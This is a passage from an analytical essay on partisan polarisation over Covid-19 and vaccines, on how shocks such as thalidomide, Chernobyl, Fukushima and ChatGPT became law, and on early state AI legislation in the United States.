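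No one asked the public to do anything, either. People bought sunscreen or a faster computer without having to take a position on how manufacturers had made it. No government closed schools or required injections because of nanotechnology. The researchers had people in the experiment read about the risks, but few people outside it had a reason to. Party conflict, a serious accident and a demand on the public were all missing, so the case can't show which of them mattered most.

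### Democrats and Republicans in March 2020

The partisan division over Covid-19 came before the vaccines and shaped how people received them. For *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages*, Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021) surveyed 3,000 American adults on 20–23 March 2020, a week after President Trump declared a national emergency. They asked 38 questions about behaviour, worries and policy, and adjusted the results for age, sex, race, education, income, state and how rural each person's county was.

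After these adjustments, Democrats were 19 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have looked for information about the virus, 17 points more likely to be avoiding contact with others and 12 points more likely to be avoiding gatherings. Even hand-washing showed a gap of 9 points. The public was broadly cautious, with 77% of all respondents avoiding gatherings, but party predicted responses better than anything else the researchers measured. They used a statistical procedure to select the most useful predictors from 87 candidates. Being a Democrat was selected for 31 of the 38 questions, and the next most frequent predictor, having only a high-school education, was selected for 17.

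Republicans were less worried about the virus than Democrats but more willing to restrict international travel and tax imports because of it. Both parties favoured measures similar to those they already wanted on trade, immigration and health care.

Self-interest explains little of the party gap. Democrats tended to live in the cities that the virus reached first, but local cases and deaths did not account for the gap. Income mattered more than party on one question, whether people had changed their travel plans. Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, used smartphone locations and 13,334 survey responses to follow the gap from April 2020 to February 2021. It persisted even among people at high risk of dying. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a study of 6,383 Americans in which party also predicted attitudes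 better than whether someone had lost a job or wages.

Gadarian and colleagues can't show that party caused the differences, and some respondents may have reported what they thought a good Democrat or Republican would do. No earlier survey about Covid-19 existed for comparison, so the loyalty test is hard to apply. Ryan and co-authors (2020) partly solved this problem with a panel they had first interviewed before the outbreak. People's dislike of the other party was strongly associated with how they later reacted to the pandemic, so arguments about masks and lockdowns can't fully explain the hostility.

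Previous epidemics suggest that Republicans don't always take disease less seriously than Democrats do. In 2014, when Barack Obama was president, Republicans were more worried about Ebola. Fixed values alone don't easily explain this, but it makes sense if people pay attention to what their own leaders say and which party is in power.

Party leaders had given the public different messages. In *Elusive consensus*, Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020) analysed tweets about COVID-19 from members of Congress. Democrats wrote more about public health, personal safety and workers, while Republicans wrote more about China, business and reopening the economy. The researchers could identify a writer's party from the content of a tweet 76% of the time, according to a summary in *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information*. Always guessing "Democrat" would have been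 right more than half the time, because Democrats posted more about the virus. The parties' messages differed most in mid-February, about a month before Gadarian and colleagues surveyed the public. Elite-cue theory predicts that leaders will divide before the public does, although politicians may also have been responding to what they expected their voters to think.

### Canada

Canada faced the same virus with different political leadership. Merkley and colleagues collected 33,142 tweets by members of the federal parliament from January to late March 2020, and read the 1,260 that mentioned Covid-19. None said the danger was exaggerated. Members of all three parties they studied, including the opposition Conservatives, encouraged people to keep their distance and wash their hands.

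The researchers then surveyed 2,499 Canadians on 2–6 April. After adjusting for ideology and personal characteristics, they found no significant differences between supporters of the three parties in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they avoided others. In 87 municipalities, people also searched online for "coronavirus" about as much whether or not the area voted Conservative.

Canadians did divide by ideology. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most consistently left-wing people rated the seriousness of the virus at 0.87 and the most consistently right-wing at 0.71. So values probably mattered in Canada too, but without a quarrel between party leaders, they did not produce a party division. Adjusting for ideology makes the differences between parties look slightly smaller than they were, since supporters of different parties tend to differ in ideology. Merkley and colleagues say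 the remaining party differences were very small.

The comparison is good evidence for elite cues but not proof, because the two countries also differ in their health systems, their news media and how strongly people identify with a party. Brazil offers some support, since its president, Jair Bolsonaro, also dismissed the danger. Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024) found in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* that excess deaths reached higher peaks in municipalities where he had won more votes, although figures for whole municipalities can't show whether his own voters died. The Canadian consensus had weakened by early 2022, when truck drivers occupied the centre of Ottawa to protest against vaccine requirements and some Conservative politicians supported them.

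### The vaccines before and after the election

Vaccines usually take years to develop, but American regulators had authorised two for Covid-19 by December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Trump administration had paid for much of the work through a programme called Operation Warp Speed, and Republican politicians were proud of it. *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* examined 14,519 tweets by state and federal legislators from February to December 2020, in which Republicans were more likely to use words such as "innovation" and "record time".

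Republicans were never as keen on the vaccine as Democrats, though they should have been at least as keen if voters simply followed their leaders. *Why are some people reluctant to be vaccinated for COVID-19?* found a strong association between party and vaccine intentions as early as May and June 2020. Pew Research Center's surveys cover the later months. The figures include people who lean towards a party, and those for February include people who had already had an injection.

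| Would get a Covid-19 vaccine | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (D − R) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020 | 79% | 65% | +14 |
| September 2020 | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| November 2020 | 69% | 50% | +19 |
| February 2021 | 83% | 56% | +27 |

Between May and September, the share of people who intended to get vaccinated fell by 21 points in both parties, so the common shift was −21 and the gap did not change. Many people feared that regulators would approve a vaccine too soon. Between September and February, the share rose by 25 points among Democrats and 12 among Republicans, so the common shift was +18.5 and the gap grew by 13 points. The vaccines passed the loyalty test for absorption in this second period because party predicted people's intentions better than before.

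The figures don't show that the election caused this, because successful trial results, the first injections and the change of president all came within three months. *Demographic Differences in Compliance with COVID-19 Vaccination Timing and Completion Guidelines* also cites research with a different pattern, in which Democrats' intentions to get vaccinated stayed level while Republicans' fell, though the gap grew there too.

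Leaders had sent mixed messages before the election. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, said in October that she would take a vaccine if doctors recommended it but not if Trump alone did. In an experiment that month, reported in *Endorsements vs. information*, about two-thirds of people who saw no endorsement intended to be vaccinated. An endorsement from Trump lowered intentions by 9 points on average and divided the parties, presumably because it put Democrats off. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, raised intentions by 5.5 points, with no difference between parties. When people saw both, Fauci's endorsement cancelled the effect of Trump's.

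Republicans had spent most of the year hearing that the virus was not very dangerous, which made a new vaccine seem less necessary. After January 2021, a Democratic president, Joe Biden, was also the one urging them to take it. Either reason could explain why Trump's pride in the vaccine did not persuade more of them. Some Republican politicians and commentators were also spreading false claims about its dangers. Views about compulsory vaccination may also have mattered. In the survey from May and June 2020, people who thought the authorities should be able to require vaccination were less likely to refuse it themselves, and this was equally true of Democrats and Republicans.

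### Could Republican leaders change Republican minds?

In *Elite Party Cues Increase Vaccination Intentions among Republicans*, Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021) tested whether endorsements by Republican leaders could still make Republicans more willing to get vaccinated. They randomly assigned 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans to see endorsements of the vaccine by Republican leaders including Trump, endorsements by Democratic leaders including Biden, or neutral material. Vaccination intentions were 7.0% higher among those who saw the Republican endorsements than among those who saw the Democratic ones, and 5.7% higher than among those who saw the neutral material. The Democratic endorsements made participants less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

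This fits elite-cue theory well, but the effect is modest, and participants reported only whether they intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. They answered soon after seeing the material, while people outside an experiment would also hear from politicians and commentators who disagreed. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) also found that people who watched a video of Trump's endorsement were 85% more likely to answer "yes" rather than "no" about getting vaccinated than people who saw no video. But the study had only 387 participants in three groups, so the estimate is imprecise.

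The best evidence on behaviour comes from *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*. In October 2021, researchers spent about $100,000 showing YouTube users in 1,014 randomly chosen counties a short video of Trump recommending the Covid-19 vaccine. They estimated that the video led to about 103 extra vaccinations per county, or about 104,000 in total. Each one cost only about a dollar, but 27% of American adults were still unvaccinated that month, and 60% of them were Republicans.

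Trump had also influenced people in the opposite direction. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes an experiment after the 2016 election in which researchers showed some of 316 participants his earlier tweets against vaccines and others his tweets about golf. The anti-vaccine tweets made his supporters more hesitant about vaccination.

Not every study found that endorsements worked. *Assessing the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine lotteries* cites earlier work in which neither Trump nor the World Health Organization changed Republicans' intentions. *The Effects of Source Cues and Issue Frames During COVID-19* reports that, only two months into the crisis, varying who gave health advice and how they presented it made no detectable difference. Such cues may have little further effect on people who have a firm view or have already heard them.

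### Deaths in Ohio and Florida

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, looked for the consequences in death records. They matched 538,159 deaths of people aged 25 or over in Ohio and Florida, from 2018 to 2021, to voter files from 2017. They used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many to expect in each county, party and age group without the pandemic, then counted the excess as

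excess death rate = (observed deaths − expected deaths) / expected deaths

| Period | Republicans | Democrats | Adjusted gap (R − D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | +7.7 points |

The gap in excess death rates between Republicans and Democrats appeared only after every adult in the two states could get a vaccine. The Republican rate was then 43% higher, and the gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates. We would expect this pattern if Republicans died more often because fewer of them were vaccinated.

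The study has several weaknesses. The researchers did not know who was vaccinated or what anyone died of. Nearly all the difference came from Ohio, and the gap in Florida was not statistically significant. In only one age group, 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. Republicans may also have differed in underlying illness or health insurance in ways that mattered more once the Delta variant arrived. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* found that ideology had become a better predictor of health during the 2010s, before Covid-19 vaccines existed.

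The 43% also depends heavily on the estimate for Democrats. An earlier version of the study, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found a gap of 10.4 points after vaccines became available, which is not very different from 7.7. But it put the Democratic excess at only about 7%, so the Republican rate came out 153% higher. The gap in percentage points is more reliable than the relative difference.

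Factors other than vaccines could also have caused a difference in deaths between the parties. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that between October 2020 and February 2021, before most adults could be vaccinated, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties. Wallace and colleagues found no such gap between individual voters before April 2021. This may be because they compared people in only two states, or because county figures also reflect differences between places other than party.

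### When a new subject divides the parties

Public disagreement between party leaders seems to be the most important condition for opinion to divide by party. It is the clearest difference between the United States and Canada in early 2020. Cues from political elites explain the speed and direction of the American division better than values or interests do. They don't explain as well why Republicans were less favourable than Democrats towards a vaccine that their own president's administration had funded.

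Cultural cognition fits the nanotechnology experiment best, where people divided without hearing from any leader. It also fits the ideological gap in Canada. But the experiment's effects were small, and people can be ready to disagree for years without doing so, as happened with nanotechnology. Shared values probably do more to determine which cues people find believable than to start party conflicts.

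The other necessary condition for a partisan divide may be that the public has to do something. Covid-19 policy required people to close businesses, cover their faces and eventually get vaccinated, so almost everyone had to take a position. People's interests explain some differences in how they responded, such as who changed their travel plans, but not why high-risk Republicans and Democrats behaved so differently. Trust is a better explanation, particularly for the fall in vaccine intentions when Trump endorsed a vaccine shortly before an election, though its effect there is hard to separate from that of the partisan cue itself.

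Leaders have less control over a partisan division once it has formed. In August 2021 Trump told supporters at a rally in Alabama that he recommended the Covid-19 vaccine, and some of them booed.

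## How a shock becomes law, and why the same accident changes policy in one country and not another

Widespread alarm about a technology does not determine what a legislature passes. Congress passed a school-aid act within eleven months of Sputnik, but considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA and passed none. The best-known explanation is John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, in which a shock changes policy only if someone already has a proposal ready and political conditions happen to favour it.

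### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people who worked on federal health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He started from the "garbage can" model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen had published in 1972 to explain how universities make decisions. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that, in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. For example, a university committee might meet about a budget shortfall and adopt a new timetable that one member has wanted for years.

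Kingdon thought that governments often work in the same way. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, set out the model as researchers now use it:

1. Problems: governments live with many bad conditions and treat only a few as problems. Officials take notice when an indicator such as unemployment worsens, when a focusing event occurs or when an existing programme fails. Even then, somebody has to persuade them that the government should deal with it.
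2. Proposals: specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups develop policies, often with no current problem in mind. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is workable and affordable, suits the specialists' values and could win a majority.
3. Politics: elections, interest groups and the "national mood", meaning what politicians believe the public wants, change for reasons of their own.
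4. The window: a crisis, a change of government or a swing in the mood opens a policy window. A good new proposal can't open one by itself.
5. The advocate: a "policy entrepreneur", who has usually been promoting a proposal for some time, presents it as the answer to the problem or as a good fit for the new government. An elected leader then has to find a majority for it, often by making concessions.

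Kingdon called the first three "streams" because each follows its own course until an advocate joins them. The second, proposals, is usually the slowest. In passages that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reprints, he compares proposals to molecules in the "primeval soup" before life began. Specialists try out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and combine them. This "softening up" can take years, whereas public attention may last only weeks, so an advocate who starts drafting after the shock will probably be too late.

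### Can the model be wrong?

If Kingdon is right, the laws passed after a shock should consist mostly of proposals that predate it, some of which may have little to do with the shock. Similar shocks should also produce different results, depending on which proposals were ready and who was in power.

Critics object that the model can explain any result. In *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Mucciaroni points out that a government's agenda consists by definition of conditions its leaders consider problems, and that nothing reaches it unless powerful people allow it. Every item on the agenda must therefore involve a recognised problem and favourable politics. An analyst can also say that a bill passed because the politics were favourable or failed because they were not.

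Mucciaroni also doubts that the streams are as separate as Kingdon supposed, because experts design proposals to appeal to politicians, and politicians look for problems that suit their goals. He thinks the model is better at explaining when an agenda changes than why, because it leaves out slow influences such as institutions, political culture and the effects of earlier policies.

In *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, two of the model's later developers, try to answer the first objection by reducing the model to one hypothesis, that an agenda is more likely to change if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. This hypothesis could be false, but researchers can test it only if they can tell whether the streams were ready without looking at the result, and if they include cases in which nothing changed.

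Much of the research does not meet this standard. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg count 645 articles that applied the model between 2000 and 2022, and say that the vast majority of such work is case studies. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, reviewed 41 articles, most of which a leading proponent had chosen to illustrate the approach. Few engaged seriously with wider theory, and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's concepts. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge that researchers have defined and measured those concepts inconsistently.

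A fairer test would count a proposal as ready only if someone had written it down before the shock, and would include governments that did nothing afterward.

### Thalidomide and a bill about drug prices

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the price of medicines. His staff presented evidence that companies were selling some drugs for many times what they cost to make. Witnesses complained that companies patented slight variations on existing drugs and promoted medicines that did not work. Kefauver saw ineffective drugs as partly a price problem, because patients were paying for medicines that did not help them.

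He introduced a bill in April 1961. Its most radical measures would have required a company with an important new drug to license it to competitors after three years, and allowed a patent on a modified version of an existing drug only if it worked significantly better. Less controversially, the bill would have made companies prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, that a new drug was effective.

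Wilbur Cohen, a health official in the Kennedy administration, told the historian Richard McFadyen (1973) that he began requesting transcripts of the hearings in 1959 or 1960 because drug prices mattered to his work on health insurance. But according to *Orphans in the Market*, the original bill lacked enough support in the Senate. In June 1962 administration officials and Senate staff met drug-company lawyers without telling Kefauver and agreed on a much weaker version, which he denounced on the Senate floor.

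A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. Thousands of them gave birth to children with missing or shortened limbs. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany in November 1961. In September 1960, an American company had applied to sell it, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who handled the application, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe and never approved it.

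On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* published a story by Morton Mintz about the FDA "heroine" who had kept thalidomide off the market. Mintz later noted that the American press had already reported widely on the birth defects abroad. His story added that the United States had narrowly avoided the same harm, and it credited one person with preventing it. Kefauver's staff had given Mintz the tip, so they helped open the policy window they needed. This supports Mucciaroni's doubts that problems, policies and politics develop in separate streams.

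The Senate passed a strengthened bill unanimously in August, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October, 87 days after the story. The newspaper report *SENATE APPROVES DRUG SAFETY BILL; VOTE UNANIMOUS* described the vote as a victory for Kefauver, but its headline also said that he had lost his bid to drive down prices. The bill no longer included compulsory licensing or the limits on patents.

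The act's most important measure required "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective. Kefauver had proposed this requirement seven months before the West German company withdrew thalidomide. Thalidomide was an effective sedative but unsafe, and Kelsey had been able to block it under a 1938 law that already required evidence of safety. Evidence of effectiveness is arguably still relevant to safety, because regulators can't decide whether a risk is worth taking unless they know that a drug works.

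Other parts of the act addressed the scandal more directly. Until 1962 a company could give an unapproved drug to any qualified investigator if the label said it was for investigational use. The company seeking approval to sell thalidomide in the United States had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand doctors in this way. The act gave the FDA control over such testing and generally required doctors to obtain patients' consent.

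In *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, FDA commissioner Hamburg wrote that the amendments were Congress's response to the children malformed by thalidomide. This explains the timing of the amendments well but their content poorly. Thalidomide made it very hard to vote against stricter drug testing, but it gave nobody a new reason to support cheaper drugs, so the industry could keep fighting the patent measures without appearing to oppose drug safety.

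The drug law of 1938 has a similar history. A reform bill had been stuck in Congress for four years when a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people in 1937. We can't tell from two successes how often a scandal gets a stalled bill passed, because historians rarely write about the bills that stayed stalled. But the two cases suggest that a law can be sound even if the scandal behind it is a poor argument for it. When the FDA later applied the 1962 standard to drugs it had approved since 1938, it found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

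### Chernobyl and the two conventions

The same process can happen between states, although no single legislature can make the decision. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published two sets of voluntary guidelines. The first, from 1984, covered how countries could help one another after a nuclear accident, and the second, from 1985, covered how they should share information about radiation crossing a border. Few governments had paid much attention to either.

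Governments on both sides of the Cold War soon called for countries to alert each other to nuclear accidents. On 5 May the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, called for a convention obliging countries to report such accidents. In a television address on 14 May, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system of prompt warning. Government experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and turned the guidelines into two draft treaties. A special session of the agency's conference adopted both on 26 September.

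Under the Convention on Early Notification, a country must tell its neighbours and the International Atomic Energy Agency at once if an accident may send a significant amount of radiation across its borders. The Convention on Assistance sets out how countries can request and provide help, but does not oblige anyone to give it. The nuclear powers promised to report accidents with nuclear weapons too, but neither convention requires them to.

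Neither convention set rules for building or running reactors, even though the design of the Soviet reactor and the way its operators ran it had caused the accident. States did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing one another's reports. The agency moved so quickly in 1986 because it had drafts ready, but it also mattered that every government wanted warnings from its neighbours and gave up little by providing them. The Baruch Plan of 1946, by contrast, would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors.

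The response to Covid-19 shows that an existing agency is not enough to turn a shock into international law quickly. The World Health Organization (WHO) had far more experience of epidemics than the International Atomic Energy Agency had of reactor explosions before Chernobyl. WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, but they adopted it only in 2025, without the United States and with rules on sharing pathogens still unresolved. Those rules involve vaccines and money. Governments also disagreed about how the pandemic had begun, whereas they had little room to dispute the source of the radiation that reached Sweden from Chernobyl in 1986.

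The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the gases that destroy ozone, had even more preparation behind it. Governments had already adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985, almost two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. The discovery therefore can't have caused the convention, although AI Impacts lists the convention among its results. The convention set no limits on the gases but created a framework for adding them, and the discovery probably helped governments agree on those limits.

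### Fukushima and Germany

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. European governments' responses to the accident are easier to compare than responses to most technical shocks. The governments all learned of it on the same day, none of their countries suffered measurable harm from it, and none faced a comparable tsunami risk. Any large differences in their responses must therefore have come mainly from differences between the countries. But the countries differed in many ways, so the comparison is still much weaker than an experiment.

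Germans had been arguing about nuclear power for more than thirty years. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west. The Greens, who grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, entered the national parliament in 1983, and the Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. In 2000, when the two parties governed together, they agreed with the electricity companies to phase out nuclear power. A 2002 law limited reactors to an average life of about 32 years, so the last would close in the early 2020s.

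Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats wanted to keep Germany's nuclear reactors running for longer. On 28 October 2010 parliament extended their operating lives by about twelve years on average, with eight for the older reactors and fourteen for the rest. Opponents organised large protests and prepared to challenge the law in court. The Fukushima accident happened less than five months after the vote.

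On 14 March Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day she announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would shut down for that period; an eighth was already out of service. The timing raised doubts about her motives, because Baden-Württemberg was to hold a state election on 27 March. Christian Democrats had led the state since 1953, and its premier, Stefan Mappus, was one of the party's most prominent supporters of nuclear power. According to leaked minutes, the economics minister told industrialists that the coming state elections had influenced the decision. The industry federation that took the minutes said they were wrong.

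The moratorium did not keep the Christian Democrats in power in Baden-Württemberg, if that was its aim. Their share of the vote fell from 44.2% to 39.0%, while the Greens' share doubled from 11.7% to 24.2%. The Greens and Social Democrats formed a government under Winfried Kretschmann, the first Green to lead a German state. Nuclear power was probably not the only reason for the result, since many voters were also angry about an expensive new railway station in Stuttgart.

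New technical information does not explain Germany's decision to close its reactors. In May the government's reactor safety commission reported that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been. A separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79, with eight abstentions, to close eight reactors permanently and the remaining nine in stages by the end of 2022. When Russia cut gas supplies after invading Ukraine, the government postponed the last three closures to 15 April 2023.

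The 2011 law closed the oldest reactors sooner than the 2002 law would have, but the final shutdown date was much the same. By the agenda test, existing politics had clearly absorbed the accident, because Germany adopted a policy that one side had already passed and the other had just weakened. The result differs under the camps test, because Merkel's parties changed sides and left almost no one in parliament to defend nuclear power.

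Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors outlasted the public support that had helped produce it. In April 2023 the pollster Infratest dimap found that 59% of Germans thought closing the last reactors was wrong and 34% thought it was right.

### The same accident elsewhere

Public opinion does not fully explain why the same accident changes policy in one country and not another. GlobeScan asked about nuclear power in 2005 and again, for the BBC, between July and September 2011, after the Fukushima accident. The share who opposed building new reactors rose by 17 points in both Germany (from 73% to 90%) and France (from 66% to 83%), yet Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 and France closed none. In Britain, support for building new reactors rose slightly, from 33% to 37%. Because the polls were six years apart, they don't show how much of any change Fukushima caused.

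The countries also differed in how much they relied on nuclear power and whether they had ever decided to give it up.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Earlier decision against nuclear power | Response in 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | About 22% | Law of 2002, weakened in 2010 | Closed 8 of 17 reactors and set dates for the rest |
| Italy | None | Referendum of 1987 | Voters stopped plans for new reactors |
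| Sweden | About 40% | Referendum of 1980, reversed in 2010 | Kept its policy |
| France | About 75% | None | Reviewed safety and kept its reactors |
| Britain | About 16% | None | Reviewed safety and kept its plans for new reactors |

Britain relied on nuclear power less than Germany did, so dependence alone can't explain why it carried on with nuclear power after Fukushima. Its energy secretary, Chris Huhne, was a Liberal Democrat who had once opposed new reactors, but his party had agreed not to block them when it joined a coalition with the Conservatives in 2010. Huhne asked the chief nuclear inspector to review the accident, who found no reason to restrict British plants. In June 2011 the government confirmed eight sites as suitable for new ones. The previous Labour government had also supported new reactors, so voters who wanted to punish the coalition for this decision had no large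 party to turn to.

France's main parties had also supported nuclear power for decades. President Nicolas Sarkozy defended it after the Fukushima accident and ordered a safety review. Policy began to change only when the opposition Socialists, who needed the Greens as allies for the 2012 elections, promised to reduce the nuclear share of electricity from 75% to 50% by 2025. They won, and put the target into law in 2015. Later governments postponed the target and then dropped it. The only nuclear plant France has closed since the accident is Fessenheim, whose two reactors shut down in 2020.

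Italy shut its reactors after Chernobyl, when voters turned against them in a 1987 referendum. Silvio Berlusconi's government planned to build new ones, and its opponents had collected enough signatures for another referendum before the Fukushima accident. The government suspended its plans and then tried to repeal the disputed law, which might have made the vote unnecessary. The referendum went ahead in June 2011, and 94% voted against the plans. Turnout was about 55%, just above the 50% required for the result to count. The accident may have mattered most by raising turnout, although unpopular laws on water and the prosecution of ministers were also on the ballot.

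### Does an older dispute explain the difference?

Germany and Italy both had an earlier decision against nuclear power to restore, while Britain and France had none. This supports the idea that Fukushima changed policy where an anti-nuclear movement had already won once, but Sweden is an exception. Swedes voted in 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, to phase out nuclear power. In June 2010, under a centre-right government, parliament voted 174 to 172 to allow old reactors to be replaced. That reversal was as recent as Germany's and passed by a much smaller margin, but the government kept it after Fukushima.

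One possible reason is that Sweden had held a national election in September 2010 and would not hold another for four years, while Germany had a state election 16 days after the tsunami and Italy was due to hold a referendum. Another possible reason is that Sweden would have found it much harder than Germany to replace its nuclear electricity.

Switzerland helps a little in choosing between these explanations. It got about the same share of its electricity from nuclear power as Sweden did, and its voters had imposed a ten-year ban on new reactors in 1990. In May 2011, five months before a national election, its government decided not to replace its five reactors when they reached the end of their lives. This suggests that the electoral calendar mattered and that heavy dependence on nuclear power did not make a phase-out impossible. But the Swiss decision was also cheaper than the German one,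 because it closed no reactors immediately.

The best explanation is probably that policy changes where an older dispute has already produced a plan and a party that would gain from adopting it, and where an upcoming vote makes the government fear that party. Six countries are too few to establish this, and it is easy to fit an explanation to cases whose outcomes are already known. A country that shut its reactors because of Fukushima, despite having no organised opposition to nuclear power and no upcoming vote, would count strongly against this explanation.

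Japan is a separate case, because the Fukushima disaster forced more than 100,000 people there from their homes. Even this direct harm did not guarantee a lasting change of policy. All of Japan's reactors had stopped by May 2012, but that December voters returned to power the Liberal Democratic Party, which wanted to restart them. The first reactor to meet the new safety rules restarted in August 2015.

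### ChatGPT and the EU AI Act

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Union was already halfway through writing a law on AI. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had published a draft in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament then each prepared amendments before negotiating a common text.

The 2021 draft regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. For example, it would have classed software for choosing job applicants as high-risk, but not most video games. This left no obvious place for a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and may have no particular purpose when a company releases it. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, which later called for a pause in AI development, asked the EU to cover such systems.

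| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its draft, with no rules specifically for general-purpose models |
| November 2021 | A Council draft says that releasing a general-purpose system does not by itself bring it under the law |
| May 2022 | A new Council draft applies some high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that people could use for high-risk purposes |
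| 18 November 2022 | National ambassadors agree on a Council text that keeps this approach but leaves the details to the Commission |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | Ministers formally adopt the Council text |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament votes for separate duties on "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the final rules |
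| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |

General-purpose AI was therefore already on the EU's agenda when ChatGPT was released. Governments had changed their minds about it at least once, and their ambassadors had settled on a text twelve days before the release. But the subject became much more important afterwards. The Council's text had postponed the difficult decisions, whereas Parliament wanted companies to assess and reduce the risks of their models before selling them, and to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used for training. ChatGPT plausibly caused this change, since members of Parliament were trying the chatbot while they negotiated. The dates alone don't prove it, because campaigners were already pressing for stricter rules and image generators had drawn attention to the same models earlier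 in 2022.

The new attention also brought in an older European argument about whether regulation holds back the continent's companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Parliament refused to drop the binding rules, and the negotiators compromised by dividing the models into two groups. All developers of general-purpose models must provide technical documentation and follow a policy on copyright, with some exceptions for open models. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

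The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold fits Kingdon's model poorly, because it was not in the Commission's draft, the Council's text or Parliament's. Negotiators added it in the last months of 2023, after the US government had used a similar measure in an executive order that October. The EU had the rest of its law ready when the window opened, but one of the most important provisions on general-purpose models came from a proposal that was only weeks old.

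## How AI moved from shared concern to party division before July 2026

While the EU was drafting its AI Act, Congress passed nothing comparable, and the first American rules on AI came from the states. Several passed with votes from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines what made this early agreement possible and what could end it. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and on the debates over four AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

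They describe four "partisan triggers", each of which can turn a new subject into a party dispute:

- The problem definition: a complaint that nobody can see how a program reaches its decisions is fairly new, but a complaint that it discriminates by race belongs to an old argument.
- The policy tool: legislators who accept a duty to tell people about AI may reject a ban or a new regulator.
- The participants: when insurers testify on one side and civil rights groups on the other, legislators recognise a familiar fight.
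- The policy subsystem: a bill about facial recognition can be a bill about policing, schools or privacy, and each of these subjects has its own history of party conflict.

Because AI can fall under many policy subjects, its advocates have some choice about where to place it. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It changes what the decision is about and can happen within the same committee, whereas venue shopping means seeking a different body to make the decision.

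### Idaho and Colorado

Idaho's 2019 law concerned pretrial risk assessment tools, which score defendants to help courts decide whether to release them before trial. The sponsor, Republican representative Greg Chaney, at first wanted proof that the tools were free of bias. Another legislator denied that they were biased, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers said the unfairness of the existing bail system mattered more than a "theoretical" problem with algorithms. Chaney then argued that the public at least needed to know how much weight a tool gave to each factor. The legislature removed the bias requirement and unanimously passed the rest, which opened the tools' documents to public inspection with no exception for trade secrets.

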